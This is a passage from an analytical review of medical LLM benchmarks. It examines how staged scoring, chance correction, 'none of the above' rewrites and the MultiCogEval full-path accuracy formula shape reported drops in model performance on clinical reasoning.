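A single score for a whole case combines several skills. Some researchers score them separately, often by giving the model the information it needs for one step. Brodeur and colleagues (2026), also in *Science*, did this with o1, an OpenAI reasoning model. epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026) summarises the results. On 143 of the *New England Journal of Medicine* cases, o1 included the right diagnosis in its list of possibilities 78.3% of the time and put it first 52% of the time. Clinicians judged its choice of which test to order next "exactly right" in 87.5% of cases. On written cases about how to manage a patient, its median score was 89%, against 34% for physicians using conventional resources and 41% for physicians with help from GPT-4.

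The same researchers took 76 real cases from an emergency department and graded diagnoses by o1 and physicians at three points, from first assessment to admission, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026). At the first assessment, o1 gave a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67.1% of cases, compared with 50.0% to 55.3% for the physicians. Brodeur and colleagues conclude that the model's advantage was greatest when the least information was available.

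Another study that scored each stage separately seems to contradict this. HealthDay reports in *large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* that all the models failed more than 80% of the time when asked to list the possible diagnoses, but less than 40% of the time when asked to name the final one. Rao, one of the researchers, says models "struggle at the open-ended start of a case". Both findings could be true if models do worse at the start of a case than at the end, but doctors do even worse than models at the start. The marking may also differ, since a list can include the right diagnosis but omit others that an examiner wanted.

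Separate scores are more informative than a total, but they cannot be combined into a full-case score. A model that chooses a good next test from a well-written summary may still fail to choose ten good tests in a row, because an early mistake affects all the information it receives afterwards.

### Labelling the failures

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models*, tried to record why each answer failed. Each of the 2,005 items in their benchmark requires one decision about a cancer patient, such as which treatment comes next or what information is missing. A program with fixed rules compares the model's answer with the answer key and assigns one or more of 14 failure labels. One label is for recommending treatment when the right step was to ask for more information first. Others are for answers in a format the program cannot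 read. Two oncologists checked a sample of 225 items and mostly agreed with the program.

The researchers tested nine leading models, the newest from April 2026. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made unsafe commitments three to five times as often as the seven more cautious models, without scoring higher overall. A hospital that looked only at overall scores would miss this difference. On 3% to 9% of items, models identified the correct next step while reasoning but did not give it as their final answer, so more medical knowledge would probably not fix those answers.

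The headline result is that 42.1% of the items were not solved by any model. Part of this comes from the answer key, although Zhang and colleagues read it as a limit on what current models can do. They took 1,586 items from American treatment guidelines and 419 from published reports about patients with colorectal cancer. The share that no model solved was 35.7% for the guideline items and 66.4% for the colorectal ones. The key for a colorectal item is the treatment that the patient's own doctors gave, and journals prefer to publish unusual cases, so a model that recommends the standard treatment can lose the mark. It can also lose credit for recommending capecitabine when the key lists fluorouracil, although the two drugs belong to the same class.

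The guideline items are better evidence of a real weakness because their answer key follows an agreed standard. But a language model helped generate these items from the guidelines, and any mistake in the key would tend to produce an item that no model solves. The headline result counts such items.

### A missed case of scurvy

A wrong diagnosis by itself reveals little about why a model failed. In one SDBench case, according to 凤凰网, the patient had been falling repeatedly for months and had weak legs, easy bruising, bleeding gums and missing teeth. GPT-5, working alone, concentrated on nerve damage, ordered a series of tests and ended with an explanation that combined several factors. The right answer was scurvy, which comes from a lack of vitamin C. The case counts as one wrong diagnosis, but a developer trying to prevent another would have to choose between several explanations for the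 error.

The simplest explanation is a missing fact. GPT-5 might have lacked the information that scurvy can weaken the legs as well as make the gums bleed, or that gastric bypass surgery, which this patient had undergone, can cause vitamin deficiencies. A few direct questions would show whether either fact was missing, and if so, more training on medical text might help.

Alternatively, GPT-5 may have had the knowledge and failed to apply it. The falls and weak legs suggested a nerve problem, and it may have kept to that explanation without checking what else could cause the gum symptoms. In that case, it would answer all the direct questions correctly. Training it on more textbooks would not help, but training it to revise its first impression might.

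A model could also score low because it investigated the case poorly. The gatekeeper gives information only when asked, so a model that never asks about diet may never learn that the patient eats little fruit. Even a model that suspects scurvy has to order a vitamin C test to confirm it. The final score doesn't distinguish between failing to ask about diet and not knowing about scurvy.

A model can score low for reasons unrelated to medicine. In the 2025 version of SDBench, a model had to put questions and test orders between different markers, and it could not mix the two in one turn. Even a model that has identified the test it needs can fail if it writes the order in a form the program does not accept. This happens to good models too, as DeepSeek-R1's missing interview score in the general-practice benchmark shows.

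The scoring rule could also explain the failure. SDBench gives three points out of five, which is a fail, to an answer that adds an unrelated diagnosis to the correct one. GPT-5 offered a combination of factors. If a lack of vitamin C was among them, the judge could have failed an answer that would have led a sensible doctor to the right treatment. The gatekeeper might also have contributed. It makes up results for tests that the published case doesn't mention, and an invented result that seemed to support nerve damage would have kept the model pursuing the wrong diagnosis.

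A second attempt at the case helps narrow down the cause. MAI-DxO worked on the same patient, connected the bleeding gums with the stomach operation and the lack of fruit, and ordered a vitamin C test, which confirmed scurvy. If MAI-DxO was running on GPT-5, as in the main comparison, then GPT-5 had the necessary facts and could write a valid order. In that case, the most likely cause is a failure to apply the facts or to ask the right questions, though the scoring rule could also be the cause. One success doesn't settle this, since a model can give different answers to the same case on different runs.

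In another case, a similar comparison points to a more specific fault, the failure to ask a question that costs almost nothing. A patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. In the 2025 study, o3 alone raised antibiotic poisoning as a possible cause, ordered a brain scan and other tests, and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. The MAI-DxO panel asked him about hand sanitiser before it ordered anything. He admitted drinking it, a blood test supported his account, and the bill came to $795.

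GPT-5, working alone, scored 78.9% on the 304 journal cases, missing about 64. We can't tell from that score how many it missed because it lacked a fact and how many because it asked the wrong questions.

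## What can be tested between an exam question and a full case?

Zhou and colleagues built their application level because they considered exam questions too simple to show whether a model can apply medical knowledge, and full-case tests too complex. They rewrote each multiple-choice question from MedQA and MedMCQA in three ways. Each rewrite covers the same knowledge as the original, so a change of subject cannot explain a lower score. The change of format may, and it probably explains much of the drop on one of the three tasks.

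The gap is also narrower than Zhou and colleagues suggest, because many MedQA questions already require some inference, and tests of single clinical steps fall between an exam and a full case. Still, every MedQA question lists the right answer among its options, and the rewrites target that weakness.

### Three rewrites of one question

In the MedQA question about the young man with shoulder pain, the right answer is homogentisic acid oxidase.

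The first rewrite turns the question and one option into a statement that the model must judge true or false, such as "Homogentisic acid oxidase is most likely deficient in this patient." A second statement names a wrong enzyme. Zhou and colleagues want this task to resemble a clinic, where doctors don't get a list of options.

The resemblance is only partial, because the statement already names an enzyme and the model never has to think of one. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) gave twelve models 2,576 questions from MedQA, MedMCQA and a set of cases for US exam preparation, first with four options and then with none. Average accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. Lucky guesses among four options account for only about six points of that drop. Marking may account for some of the rest, since another model compared each answer with the official one and could have marked a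 reasonable alternative wrong. Still, the size of the drop suggests that producing an answer is much harder for models than recognising one.

True-or-false statements also leave out the answer options that came with the original questions. Many exam questions ask for the most likely diagnosis or the best next step, which the test-taker picks by comparing the options. Given only the statement "The best next step is a chest X-ray", a sensible doctor might call it true even if the examiners preferred a different scan.

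The second rewrite adds a proposed answer. The model sees the question, the five options and a note that Alice chose phenylalanine hydroxylase. It must say whether Alice is right and, if not, give the correct answer. In a matching item, Alice's choice is the right enzyme. Zhou and colleagues compare this to patient care, where a doctor makes a diagnosis and then prescribes a treatment based on it.

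But the two steps in this task hardly depend on each other. A model can ignore Alice, solve the original question and compare its answer with hers. In real care, a wrong diagnosis leads to treatment for the wrong disease, and the doctor may discover the mistake only when the patient does not improve. The task is closer to giving a colleague a second opinion, and it could show whether a model agrees too easily.

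The task in the third rewrite is only to determine whether the right answer is among the options. The correct reply is yes in the version that keeps the original five options, and no in the version that replaces the right answer, homogentisic acid oxidase, with another enzyme, tyrosine aminotransferase. The prompt includes a warning that the right answer has a 50% chance of being missing. Zhou and colleagues designed this task to imitate the wide range of choices in diagnosis, where a doctor may have to consider hundreds of diseases.

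The model has to reject all five options before it can safely say no, whereas the original question only requires it to choose the best one. Doctors also need to be able to reject every option, for example when none of the diagnoses suggested so far fits the patient. But the model does not have to look beyond the five options, so it could be good at rejecting wrong diagnoses and still be poor at thinking of the right one.

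### How the scores allow for guessing

A coin flip gets half of all true-or-false statements right, while a random guess gets only a fifth of five-option questions right. Raw accuracy can therefore be misleading, as an earlier study by the same group shows. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *MultifacetEval*, rewrote 800 MedQA questions in several formats. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 answered 60.4% of the originals correctly and judged 62.2% of the statements correctly, so it seems about equally good at both. The chance-corrected score gives a different picture:

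corrected score = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

Random guessing now scores 0% and perfect answers score 100%. GPT-3.5 scores about 51% on the original questions and 24% on the statements.

The chance score is 1/N for an original question with N options, and 1/2 for both the statements and the answer-existence task. The correction task is harder to adjust for chance, because a guesser's score depends on how often it accepts the proposed answer. That answer is right in half the items, so a model that always accepts it gets half of them right without any medical knowledge. Some weak models in the 2024 study did well this way.

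The group solved this by giving less weight to items with a correct proposal. The weight comes from a calculation that assumes a guesser accepts the proposal with probability p.

- When the proposal is right, the guesser's expected score is p.
- When the proposal is wrong, the guesser must reject it and then pick the right answer from the other N − 1 options. The expected score is (1 − p)/(N − 1).

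If the items with a right proposal have weight w, the guesser's overall accuracy is:

w × p + (1 − w) × (1 − p)/(N − 1)

A guesser who agrees more often gains on the first term and loses on the second. These cancel when w = (1 − w)/(N − 1), or w = 1/N. Overall accuracy is then 1/N for any p. With five options, items with a correct proposal count for 20% of the score and items with a wrong one for 80%. A model that always agrees with Alice scores 20%, which becomes 0 after the chance correction.

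This removes the reward for blind guessing, but a model with partial knowledge can still gain or lose points depending on what it does when unsure. The table shows the expected score on each task for a model that can rule out two of four options but cannot choose between the right answer and the remaining distractor.

| Task | What the model does when unsure | Accuracy (%) | Chance (%) | Corrected score (%) |
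|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original question | Picks either remaining option | 50 | 25 | 33 |
| True-or-false statements | Flips a coin | 67 | 50 | 33 |
| | Says true | 83 | 50 | 67 |
| | Says false | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Correcting a proposed answer | Accepts or rejects the proposal | 50 | 25 | 33 |
| Answer existence | Says yes | 50 | 50 | 0 |

If the model guesses at random on statements it cannot rule out, it gets half of the true ones right. Each false statement names one of the three distractors at random, and the model can rule out two of them. It therefore gets two-thirds of the false statements right by elimination and half of the remaining third by guessing, for a total of five-sixths. The average of one-half and five-sixths is 67%, or 33% after correction for guessing, the same as on the original question. If the model instead marks every statement it cannot rule out as true, it gets all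 the true statements and two-thirds of the false ones right, and its corrected score rises to 67%.

The odds of guessing correctly therefore need not, on their own, lower a model's score on statements. The same knowledge can earn 0%, 33% or 67%, depending on how readily the model answers "true". The correction task avoids this problem because it is weighted to give the same final score however often the model accepts a doubtful proposal. The answer-existence task gives no credit for ruling out two options, because the distractor that the model cannot reject appears in both versions of the question.

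### Scores on each task

The table shows chance-corrected scores from Zhou and colleagues for five models, averaged over MedQA and MedMCQA. The last two are reasoning models.

| Model | Original questions (%) | True-or-false statements (%) | Correcting a proposed answer (%) | Answer existence (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 64.8 | 50.2 | 61.0 | 23.8 |
| GPT-4o | 71.2 | 58.8 | 66.3 | 22.4 |
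| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.1 | 53.7 | 67.4 | 6.3 |
| o3-mini | 81.3 | 67.1 | 79.9 | 46.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 81.9 | 69.7 | 81.6 | 45.3 |

The correction scores are within five points of the original scores for all five models, roughly as the calculation above predicts. This suggests that the task adds little information about strong models. It may be more useful for small ones. Llama3-8B and Qwen2-7B scored 37.3% and 36.7% on the original MedQA questions, but 6.8% and 31.6% on the correction task. A hospital choosing between them would learn of a difference that the exam scores do not show, although the averages do not reveal whether Llama3-8B agreed too often, doubted too often or failed to follow the instructions.

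Scores on the statements are 12 to 18 points lower than on the original questions. The chance correction already accounts for guessing, so something else must explain the drop. The models may rely on comparing options, as Zhou and colleagues believe. They may also be too reluctant to answer "true", or lose marks on statements about the "best" step that are hard to judge without the alternatives. A single accuracy figure cannot separate these causes, but separate figures for true and false statements would show whether the models are too reluctant to answer "true".

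Answer existence produced by far the largest drop. DeepSeek-V3's 6.3% corresponds to about 53% raw accuracy, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both scored 78.3% on the original MedQA questions, but on the answer-existence versions DeepSeek-V3 scored 5.2% and GPT-4o 33.3%. To save money, the researchers gave these two models only about a tenth of the questions, and the gap between them was much smaller on MedMCQA. Still, a result like the one on MedQA could justify a separate test if the task measures something that matters in medicine.

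### Application, or a habit of saying yes?

A model that always says yes and one that flips a coin both score 0 on answer existence after correction. Zhou and colleagues report only a combined score, so it is unclear which one DeepSeek-V3 resembled. Separate scores for questions with and without a right answer would help clarify this.

*Multimodal Large Language Models for Cystoscopic Image Interpretation and Bladder Lesion Classification* separates failing to recognise that a bladder image fits none of the listed categories from wrongly choosing "none of the above". GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised at most 27.3% of the images that fit no category, and wrongly chose "none of the above" for fewer than 3% of the others. Both models evidently had a strong tendency to choose a listed category. OpenAI's o3 recognised 45.5% of the images that fit no category before it was given any examples.

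Text questions produce similar failures. Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, tested 28 models on MMLU questions and replaced the right answer with "None of the above". Average accuracy fell from 73.8% to 35.0%. Students also did worse on such questions in an earlier experiment that Tam and colleagues cite, where the average score fell from 61.4% to 41.8%. A drop therefore does not by itself show that a model lacks some kind of reasoning that people have.

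Two further results from Tam and colleagues suggest that part of the problem is an answering habit. In the first, a small Llama model chose the right option 32.3% of the time when that option was worded "None of the above", but only 13.4% of the time when it was worded "Answer not found", even though the model's knowledge of the subject was the same in both cases.

Second, the researchers trained Llama 3 8B on questions that included a "none" option and compared it with a version trained only on ordinary questions. Accuracy rose from 28.5% to 57.7% when "none" was right, while the score on ordinary questions stayed at about 63%, so the training did not have much effect on general knowledge. But accuracy fell by about nine points on questions where "none" was wrong, which suggests that the model had partly just learned to choose "none" more often.

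*Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) reports on one model, Med-Phi, that probably has the opposite tendency, to reject the options. Most models did much worse on questions with no right answer, but Med-Phi did better on them than on the originals in Polish, though not in English. Greater medical knowledge is unlikely to explain that improvement.

Besides habit, the way a model solves the problem seems to matter. Tam and colleagues found a much smaller drop in college mathematics than in business ethics. In mathematics, a model can calculate the answer first and then find that it is not listed. Medical questions sometimes allow the same approach. A model that first works out that the man with shoulder pain lacks homogentisic acid oxidase will easily find that the altered list omits it, whereas one that just picks the most plausible enzyme listed may choose tyrosine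 aminotransferase.

This could explain why reasoning models do much better on answer existence. DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3, scored 39 points higher than V3 on this task but only 10 points higher on the original questions. Zhou and colleagues showed the models five sample questions with answers but no reasoning, which encouraged ordinary models to answer at once. When Tam and colleagues told DeepSeek-V3 to think step by step, it correctly chose "None of the above" 65.7% of the time. Tam and colleagues used different questions, but their result makes it hard to treat 6.3% as a fixed limit on what DeepSeek-V3 could do.

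### "None of the other answers"

Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tried a similar change on MedQA. They replaced the right answer in 100 questions with "None of the other answers". A clinician then checked whether this option was now correct and approved 68 of the questions. Six models answered these 68 in both their original and changed forms, with instructions to reason step by step.

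DeepSeek-R1 fell from 92.65% to 83.82%, o3-mini from 95.59% to 79.41%, and Llama-3.3-70B from 80.88% to 42.65%. The other three models lost between 26 and 37 points, though the article's text and table differ on which model lost how much. DeepSeek-R1's drop is only six questions, so its exact size is uncertain, but the weaker models' losses are too large to dismiss.

Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that truly reasons should do equally well on both forms, because the medicine has not changed. They take the drop as a sign that models match familiar patterns. But the altered form also requires more knowledge. A model that can rule out two of the four options has a 50% chance of answering the original question correctly. On the altered one, it still cannot reject the last distractor, so it will probably choose that option. Its score could fall from 50% to almost zero even though it applies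 its knowledge in the same way both times.

The study also never includes "none" as a wrong option, so a model that always chose "none" would get full marks on the altered set. Zhou and colleagues avoid this by pairing each altered question with an unaltered one.

In any test of this kind, removing the best treatment from the options can make the second-best a reasonable answer. Bedi and colleagues checked for this, and their clinician rejected 32 of the 100 altered questions. Zhou and colleagues had three doctors check a sample of the statements and distractors that GPT-4o wrote, and about 95% were sound. But even when a new distractor is plainly wrong, one of the old ones may become defensible once the correct answer is gone. If 32% of the altered MedQA questions had this fault, a model with perfect knowledge might say yes to all the faulty ones and get a corrected score of only 68%.

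The real loss is probably smaller, because newer models reject all the options on most questions that no clinician has screened. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, 2026) made the same change to 100 MedQA questions and told the models that the answer might not be listed. Claude Opus 4.8 still chose a wrong option on 18% of the questions, GPT-5.5 on 12%, Grok 4.3 on 11% and Gemini 3.5 Flash on 6%. All four had scored 92% to 96% on the original questions. On 200 MedMCQA questions, the models chose a wrong option 25% to 41% of the time. MedMCQA questions may be less suited to this change, since Zhou and colleagues also found lower answer-existence scores on them than on MedQA questions for most models.

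The warning probably helped. *Jev in Medicine* (2026) tested GPT-6 Sol without one, on a different set of medical questions. The model answered 94.6% of the ordinary questions correctly, but chose "None of the above" on only 73.9% of the questions where that was the correct answer. The same study cites an earlier result for GPT-4o on unanswerable questions. GPT-4o chose "I don't know" on 3.7% of them with a standard prompt, and on 44% to 52% with prompts that warned about such questions. A warning cannot add medical knowledge, so GPT-4o's low score with the standard prompt mostly reflected a tendency to treat every question as answerable.

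The answer-existence task therefore measures a mixture of medical knowledge, the ability to work out an answer independently and the tendency to reject a list when every option is wrong. That tendency matters for safety, since a doctor may describe a case and suggest three diagnoses that are all wrong. But a low score is weak evidence that a model cannot apply its medical knowledge, especially if a better prompt raises the score.

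### Does a new format make a new level?

The same tasks have not always counted as tests of application. *MultifacetEval* tested each fact in four ways to check whether a model had mastered it: with a multiple-choice question, a proposed answer to correct, a question with several right answers, and a true-or-false statement. A year later, the same researchers moved the correction and true-or-false tasks to the application level and added answer existence. The case for the new label is that the tasks resemble clinical work, but the resemblance is loose for all three.

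The older study also combined the results much more strictly, counting a fact as mastered only if the model answered every question about it correctly in every format. By this measure, GPT-3.5's score on the MedQA material was about 50% lower with all four formats than with multiple choice alone. Part of this drop comes from requiring more correct answers. A model that gets 80% right in each of four formats, with unrelated errors, will get all four right only 41% of the time. The rule helps find knowledge that a model can use consistently, but the drop does not show that any one format requires a higher kind of thinking.

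Chen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Generation from Domain Guidelines Informed by Bloom's Taxonomy*, create questions at several levels without starting from an exam. Their sources are a teaching handbook, the US dietary guidelines and a guide to recovery from stroke. This is useful in fields that have no large question bank, and it makes it less likely that a model has memorised the questions. The method has four steps:

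1. A language model extracts specific recommendations, such as a daily limit on alcoholic drinks, and experts check them.
2. A language model writes a short scene in which someone fails to follow one recommendation, without naming it.
3. The recommendation becomes the right answer to a multiple-choice question, and others from the same field become the distractors.
4. The question appears in four versions, labelled remember, understand, apply and analyse.

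Three experts reviewed 50 scenes in each field and found 96% acceptable overall. The division into cognitive levels is harder to defend. The "remember" version asks which recommendation the person failed to follow, the "apply" version asks which one would help next time, and the "analyse" version asks which one fits the scene best and adds the advantages and drawbacks of each option. All three use the same scene and underlying answer, so even the "remember" version requires the model to infer the missing recommendation from what happened.

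The scores do not follow Bloom's order. On the stroke-care questions, GPT-4o scored 70.6% at "remember" and 84.0% at "analyse". On teaching, it scored 71.2% at "remember", 48.2% at "apply" and 87.9% at "analyse". On diet, it scored slightly higher at "remember" (65.7%) than at "analyse" (60.6%). One possible reason for the high "analyse" scores is that the extra text about advantages and drawbacks contains clues.

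Success on one version also strongly predicted success on the others. When a model answered a lower-level version correctly, it also answered a higher-level one correctly at least 87% of the time. After a wrong answer, it got another version right at most 34% of the time. All four versions therefore seem to test largely whether the model can tell what went wrong in the scene.

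## How much do scores fall when the same knowledge is tested at three levels?

In the benchmark that Zhou and colleagues presented in 2025, the best models scored more than two-thirds lower on hospital cases than on exam questions. Much of that drop comes from the scoring rule for the cases, which gives less credit for a correct diagnosis if the model ordered only some of the tests in the patient's record. When only the diagnosis counts, scores fall by 15 to 25 percentage points from exam questions to cases, and they hardly fall from the application level to the decision level.

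### Matching hospital cases to exam questions

The benchmark, called MultiCogEval, follows three principles. Each task should suit the level it represents. All levels should cover the same medical knowledge, since a model might otherwise do worse on cases only because they involve diseases it knows less about. Scores should be comparable, so Zhou and colleagues correct for guessing.

The application level meets the second principle easily, because its tasks are rewrites of the exam questions. For the decision level, the researchers had to find patients who matched the questions. They used software that recognises medical terms to list the diseases in the MedQA and MedMCQA questions, then searched the MIMIC-IV hospital records for admissions with the corresponding diagnosis codes. They kept an admission only if a listed disease came first in the discharge diagnosis and no other listed disease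 appeared there. They then dropped every disease with ten or fewer admissions and randomly sampled 100 admissions for any disease with more than 100. This left 2,176 admissions covering 42 diseases.

Every disease in the cases comes from the exam questions, but some exam questions cover topics that appear in no case, and the recall and application scores are based on all 3,611 questions. Alkaptonuria, for example, is so rare that one hospital is unlikely to have admitted eleven people for it. The question about the young man with shoulder pain therefore probably counts towards those two scores but has no counterpart at the decision level.

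Even when a question and a case share a disease, they may require different knowledge. The question may test which gene causes the disease, while the case tests whether the model can recognise it in a patient. Scoring the first two levels only on questions about the 42 diseases would be fairer. Still, the mismatch is unlikely to explain the low scores on the cases. If anything, it should make the cases easier, because they cover illnesses common enough that one hospital had at least eleven patients with each.

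### How the case task runs

The model starts with the history of present illness, a doctor's written account of how the patient's illness developed. It then has five possible actions and must give a reason each time it chooses one:

- It can request a physical examination, which returns all the findings in the record.
- It can order laboratory tests, but it has to name the ones it wants.
- It can order microbiology tests, such as a blood culture, in the same way.
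- It can order scans, also by name, and read the radiologist's reports.
- It can give a diagnosis, which ends the case.

The model can use each action only once, so a case has at most five steps and the model must order all its laboratory tests together. A doctor who found anaemia in a blood count might then check the patient's iron, but here the model can see the iron level only if it requested that test along with the blood count. Some choices can still depend on earlier results, such as ordering a scan after finding a tender abdomen, but there are far fewer opportunities for this than in SDBench, where the doctor can keep ordering tests.

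A program compares the tests the model requested with those in the record, and can match the same test under different names. Three doctors checked a sample and found that the program had recognised about 95% of the requested items, so differences in naming explain little of the low scores.

### Full-path accuracy

The main score at the decision level combines the diagnosis with examination recall, which is the share of the examinations in the patient's record that the model ordered:

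full-path accuracy = average over admissions of (diagnosis score × examination recall)

The diagnosis score is 1 for a right diagnosis and 0 for a wrong one. The table gives worked examples for four invented admissions, each for a different disease.

| Admission | Diagnosis | Items ordered from the record | Examination recall (%) | End-point credit | Full-path credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Right | 6 of 20 | 30 | 1 | 0.30 |
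| B | Right | 20 of 40 | 50 | 1 | 0.50 |
| C | Wrong | 36 of 40 | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| D | Right | 5 of 50 | 10 | 1 | 0.10 |

The model diagnosed three of the four patients correctly, so its end-point accuracy is 75%. Its full-path accuracy is (0.30 + 0.50 + 0 + 0.10) / 4, or 22.5%. In admission D, it may have found the answer with five well-chosen tests, but it gets only a tenth of the credit. To score 75% on full-path accuracy, it would have had to order all 110 items in the records of the three patients it diagnosed correctly.

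The real calculation also gives equal weight to each disease and to each type of examination. If a record contains two scans and 28 laboratory tests, missing one scan lowers the score as much as missing 14 laboratory tests. Ordering a test that is not in the record does not lower the score.

However, the prompt tells the model to order examinations "only when necessary for diagnosis". A model that follows this instruction loses credit for every test in the record that it skips as unnecessary, so a low full-path score may partly result from following the prompt. A model that ignores the instruction and orders everything gets full credit for each correct diagnosis.

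Zhou and colleagues chose this measure because missing a critical examination can do far more harm than ordering an unnecessary one. That is a good reason to penalise a model for missing critical tests, but the formula treats everything in the record as something the model should have ordered, and these records are long. In *Evolving Interactive Diagnostic Agents in a Virtual Clinical Environment*, Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2025) found that 863 MIMIC-IV cases had an average of about 28 laboratory results, nine physical examination findings, two microbiology results and two scans each.

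The tests a hospital ordered are also a poor guide to what the patient needed. *The Landscape of Inappropriate Laboratory Testing*, a meta-analysis of studies from 1997 to 2012, found average rates of 20.6% for unnecessary testing and 44.8% for failure to order appropriate tests, although the second figure is based on far fewer measurements. *Do Laboratory Blood Tests Change Medical Care* cites an Australian hospital department where 28.6% of tests on admission and 69.3% of follow-up tests added nothing meaningful to the patient's care. If the records from the Boston hospital behind MIMIC-IV are at all similar, a model scored against them can lose credit for skipping an unnecessary test and get none for ordering a useful one that the doctors missed.

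### The drop with and without the formula

Zhou and colleagues conclude that performance falls significantly as the cognitive level rises. DeepSeek-V3 averaged 72.1% at the recall level, 42.4% at the application level and 19.4% at the decision level. Its reasoning version, DeepSeek-R1, scored 81.9%, 65.5% and 26.5%. The models in the study date from 2023 to early 2025, so their scores are out of date.

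For both models, about three-quarters of the first drop comes from the answer-existence task. The low scores on that task may partly reflect a tendency to answer "yes", so the drop is weak evidence that the models have trouble applying knowledge.

The second drop depends on how the cases are scored. The next table adds end-point accuracy, which Zhou and colleagues report for six models. The application column shows the average score on the three rewritten tasks across both exams.

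| Model | Recall level (%) | Application level (%) | Cases, end-point (%) | Cases, full-path (%) | Examination recall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.1 | 42.4 | 53.6 | 19.4 | 30.0 |
| GPT-4o | 71.2 | 49.3 | 49.2 | 19.3 | 31.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 64.8 | 45.0 | 39.6 | 15.8 | 34.4 |
| Llama3-70B | 62.3 | 39.0 | 38.1 | 18.1 | 38.8 |
| Phi4-14B | 54.4 | 36.4 | 39.2 | 12.2 | 27.1 |
| Gemma2-27B | 52.1 | 31.9 | 33.4 | 10.6 | 27.5 |

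DeepSeek-V3 diagnosed 53.6% of the cases correctly, 11 points above its score at the application level. Phi4-14B and Gemma2-27B also did slightly better on the cases, while GPT-4o and Llama3-70B scored about the same on both. Only Qwen2.5-72B did clearly worse, by 5.4 points, and multiplying its score by examination recall lowered it by another 23.8 points. On average, the six models scored 40.7% at the application level, 42.2% on the cases by end-point accuracy and 15.9% by full-path accuracy. The average drop between the last two levels therefore comes entirely from the multiplication.

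This doesn't prove that a case is as easy as a rewritten exam question, because the application average is low partly due to the answer-existence task, and the cases may contain hints. In a later check of the benchmark, clinicians were told that a diagnosis could include conditions already mentioned in the patient's history, so some histories may have come close to naming the disease.

Scores still fall from exam questions to cases when measured by end-point accuracy, with drops ranging from 15 points for Phi4-14B to 25 for Qwen2.5-72B. By full-path accuracy, the drops are 42 to 53 points. Even the smaller drop matters to a hospital, because a model that answers 70% of exam questions correctly after correction for guessing may still misdiagnose half the patients.

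The full-path scores also suggest that ordering more tests may have helped. If a model's examination recall were the same in the cases it got right and wrong, its full-path score would equal its end-point score multiplied by its average recall. For GPT-4o, that would be 15.6%, but it scored 19.3%. All six models scored higher than this calculation predicts, so they ordered a larger share of the tests in the record in the cases they diagnosed correctly. The extra tests may have led them to the answer, or straightforward patients may have had shorter records, which make high recall easier to reach.

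### Do doctors find the levels harder too?

To check that the levels differ in difficulty, Zhou and colleagues tested four clinicians with three to eight years' experience on 100 items, 20 from each task. These were 20 exam questions, 60 application items and 20 cases. The clinicians scored 68.8% on the exam questions, 54.2% on the application items and 23.5% on the cases. Their average difficulty ratings for the three levels, on a scale from 1 to 10, were 5.0, 6.0 and 7.5.

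These percentages can't be compared directly with the models' scores because they aren't corrected for guessing. They correspond to 55 right answers out of 80 (68.8%) and 130 out of 240 (54.2%), as one would expect if each clinician answered every item. Correcting for guessing lowers the 68.8% on the exam questions to about 61%. The correction matters most at the application level, where two of the three tasks are yes-or-no questions. If the clinicians did about equally well on all three tasks, their 54.2% becomes roughly 20%, slightly below their score on the cases. Their accuracy therefore supports a drop from exam questions to the other two levels, but not a further drop from application to decisions.

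The clinicians' score of 23.5% on the cases is harder to interpret. It probably includes partial credit for the tests ordered, or is an average across diseases, because no whole number of right diagnoses out of 80 gives 23.5%. If it is a full-path score, the clinicians diagnosed more than 23.5% of the patients correctly and lost credit for the same reason as the models. DeepSeek-R1 scored 26.5% on the full set of cases, so the formula may heavily penalize anyone who doesn't order every test. Twenty cases are too few for a firm comparison.

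The clinicians' difficulty ratings don't depend on a scoring formula, and they follow the expected order. But the instructions may have influenced the ratings, because the clinicians were told that the first tasks required "basic medical knowledge" and the next ones "a more complex application" of it.

### Counting only the tests that matter

A better measure would penalise a model only for omitting tests the patient needed. *DDx-TRACE* (2026) does this with published teaching cases in brain and spine imaging. At least two physicians reviewed each case and marked every imaging study as essential, optional or unnecessary. The physicians could not agree on 20 of the 211 cases, even with help from senior colleagues, so the researchers left those out of the experiments. Deciding what a patient needed is evidently hard, which may be why other researchers use the hospital's own orders instead.

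At first, the model sees only the patient's background and history. It then requests one study at a time, looks at the images and updates a list of four possible diagnoses. The benchmark reports the quality of the model's diagnosis separately from the share of essential studies it requested, so readers can see when a model diagnosed well but investigated poorly, or the reverse.

Gemini 3 Flash obtained 76.7% of the essential studies, the highest share of any model. Yet it reached an acceptable diagnosis with all the essential studies in only 30.9% of cases, which was also the best result. Gemini 3.1 Pro was slightly better at the final diagnosis but met this standard in only 25.7% of cases. The standard is strict, because missing a single essential study counts as failure, but it covers only studies that physicians considered necessary. Models from 2026 therefore still have trouble supporting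 a diagnosis properly, even when the measure avoids the flaw in the full-path formula.

The models lost more by misreading images than by choosing the wrong imaging studies. Representative models averaged 0.39 out of 1 for the diagnosis when they chose the studies themselves, and 0.42 when they received all the images at once. The average rose to 0.58 when they chose the studies but also received an expert's written description of each one. This result may not apply to text-only cases, where the model receives the radiologist's report instead of images.

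Other researchers measure diagnosis and investigation separately without asking physicians to label each test. Nori and colleagues, for example, report cost alongside accuracy. Qiu and colleagues report accuracy, examination recall and precision, which is the share of the model's orders that match the reference record. Precision shows whether a model achieved high recall by ordering everything. However, a useful test lowers precision if the hospital's doctors never ordered it.

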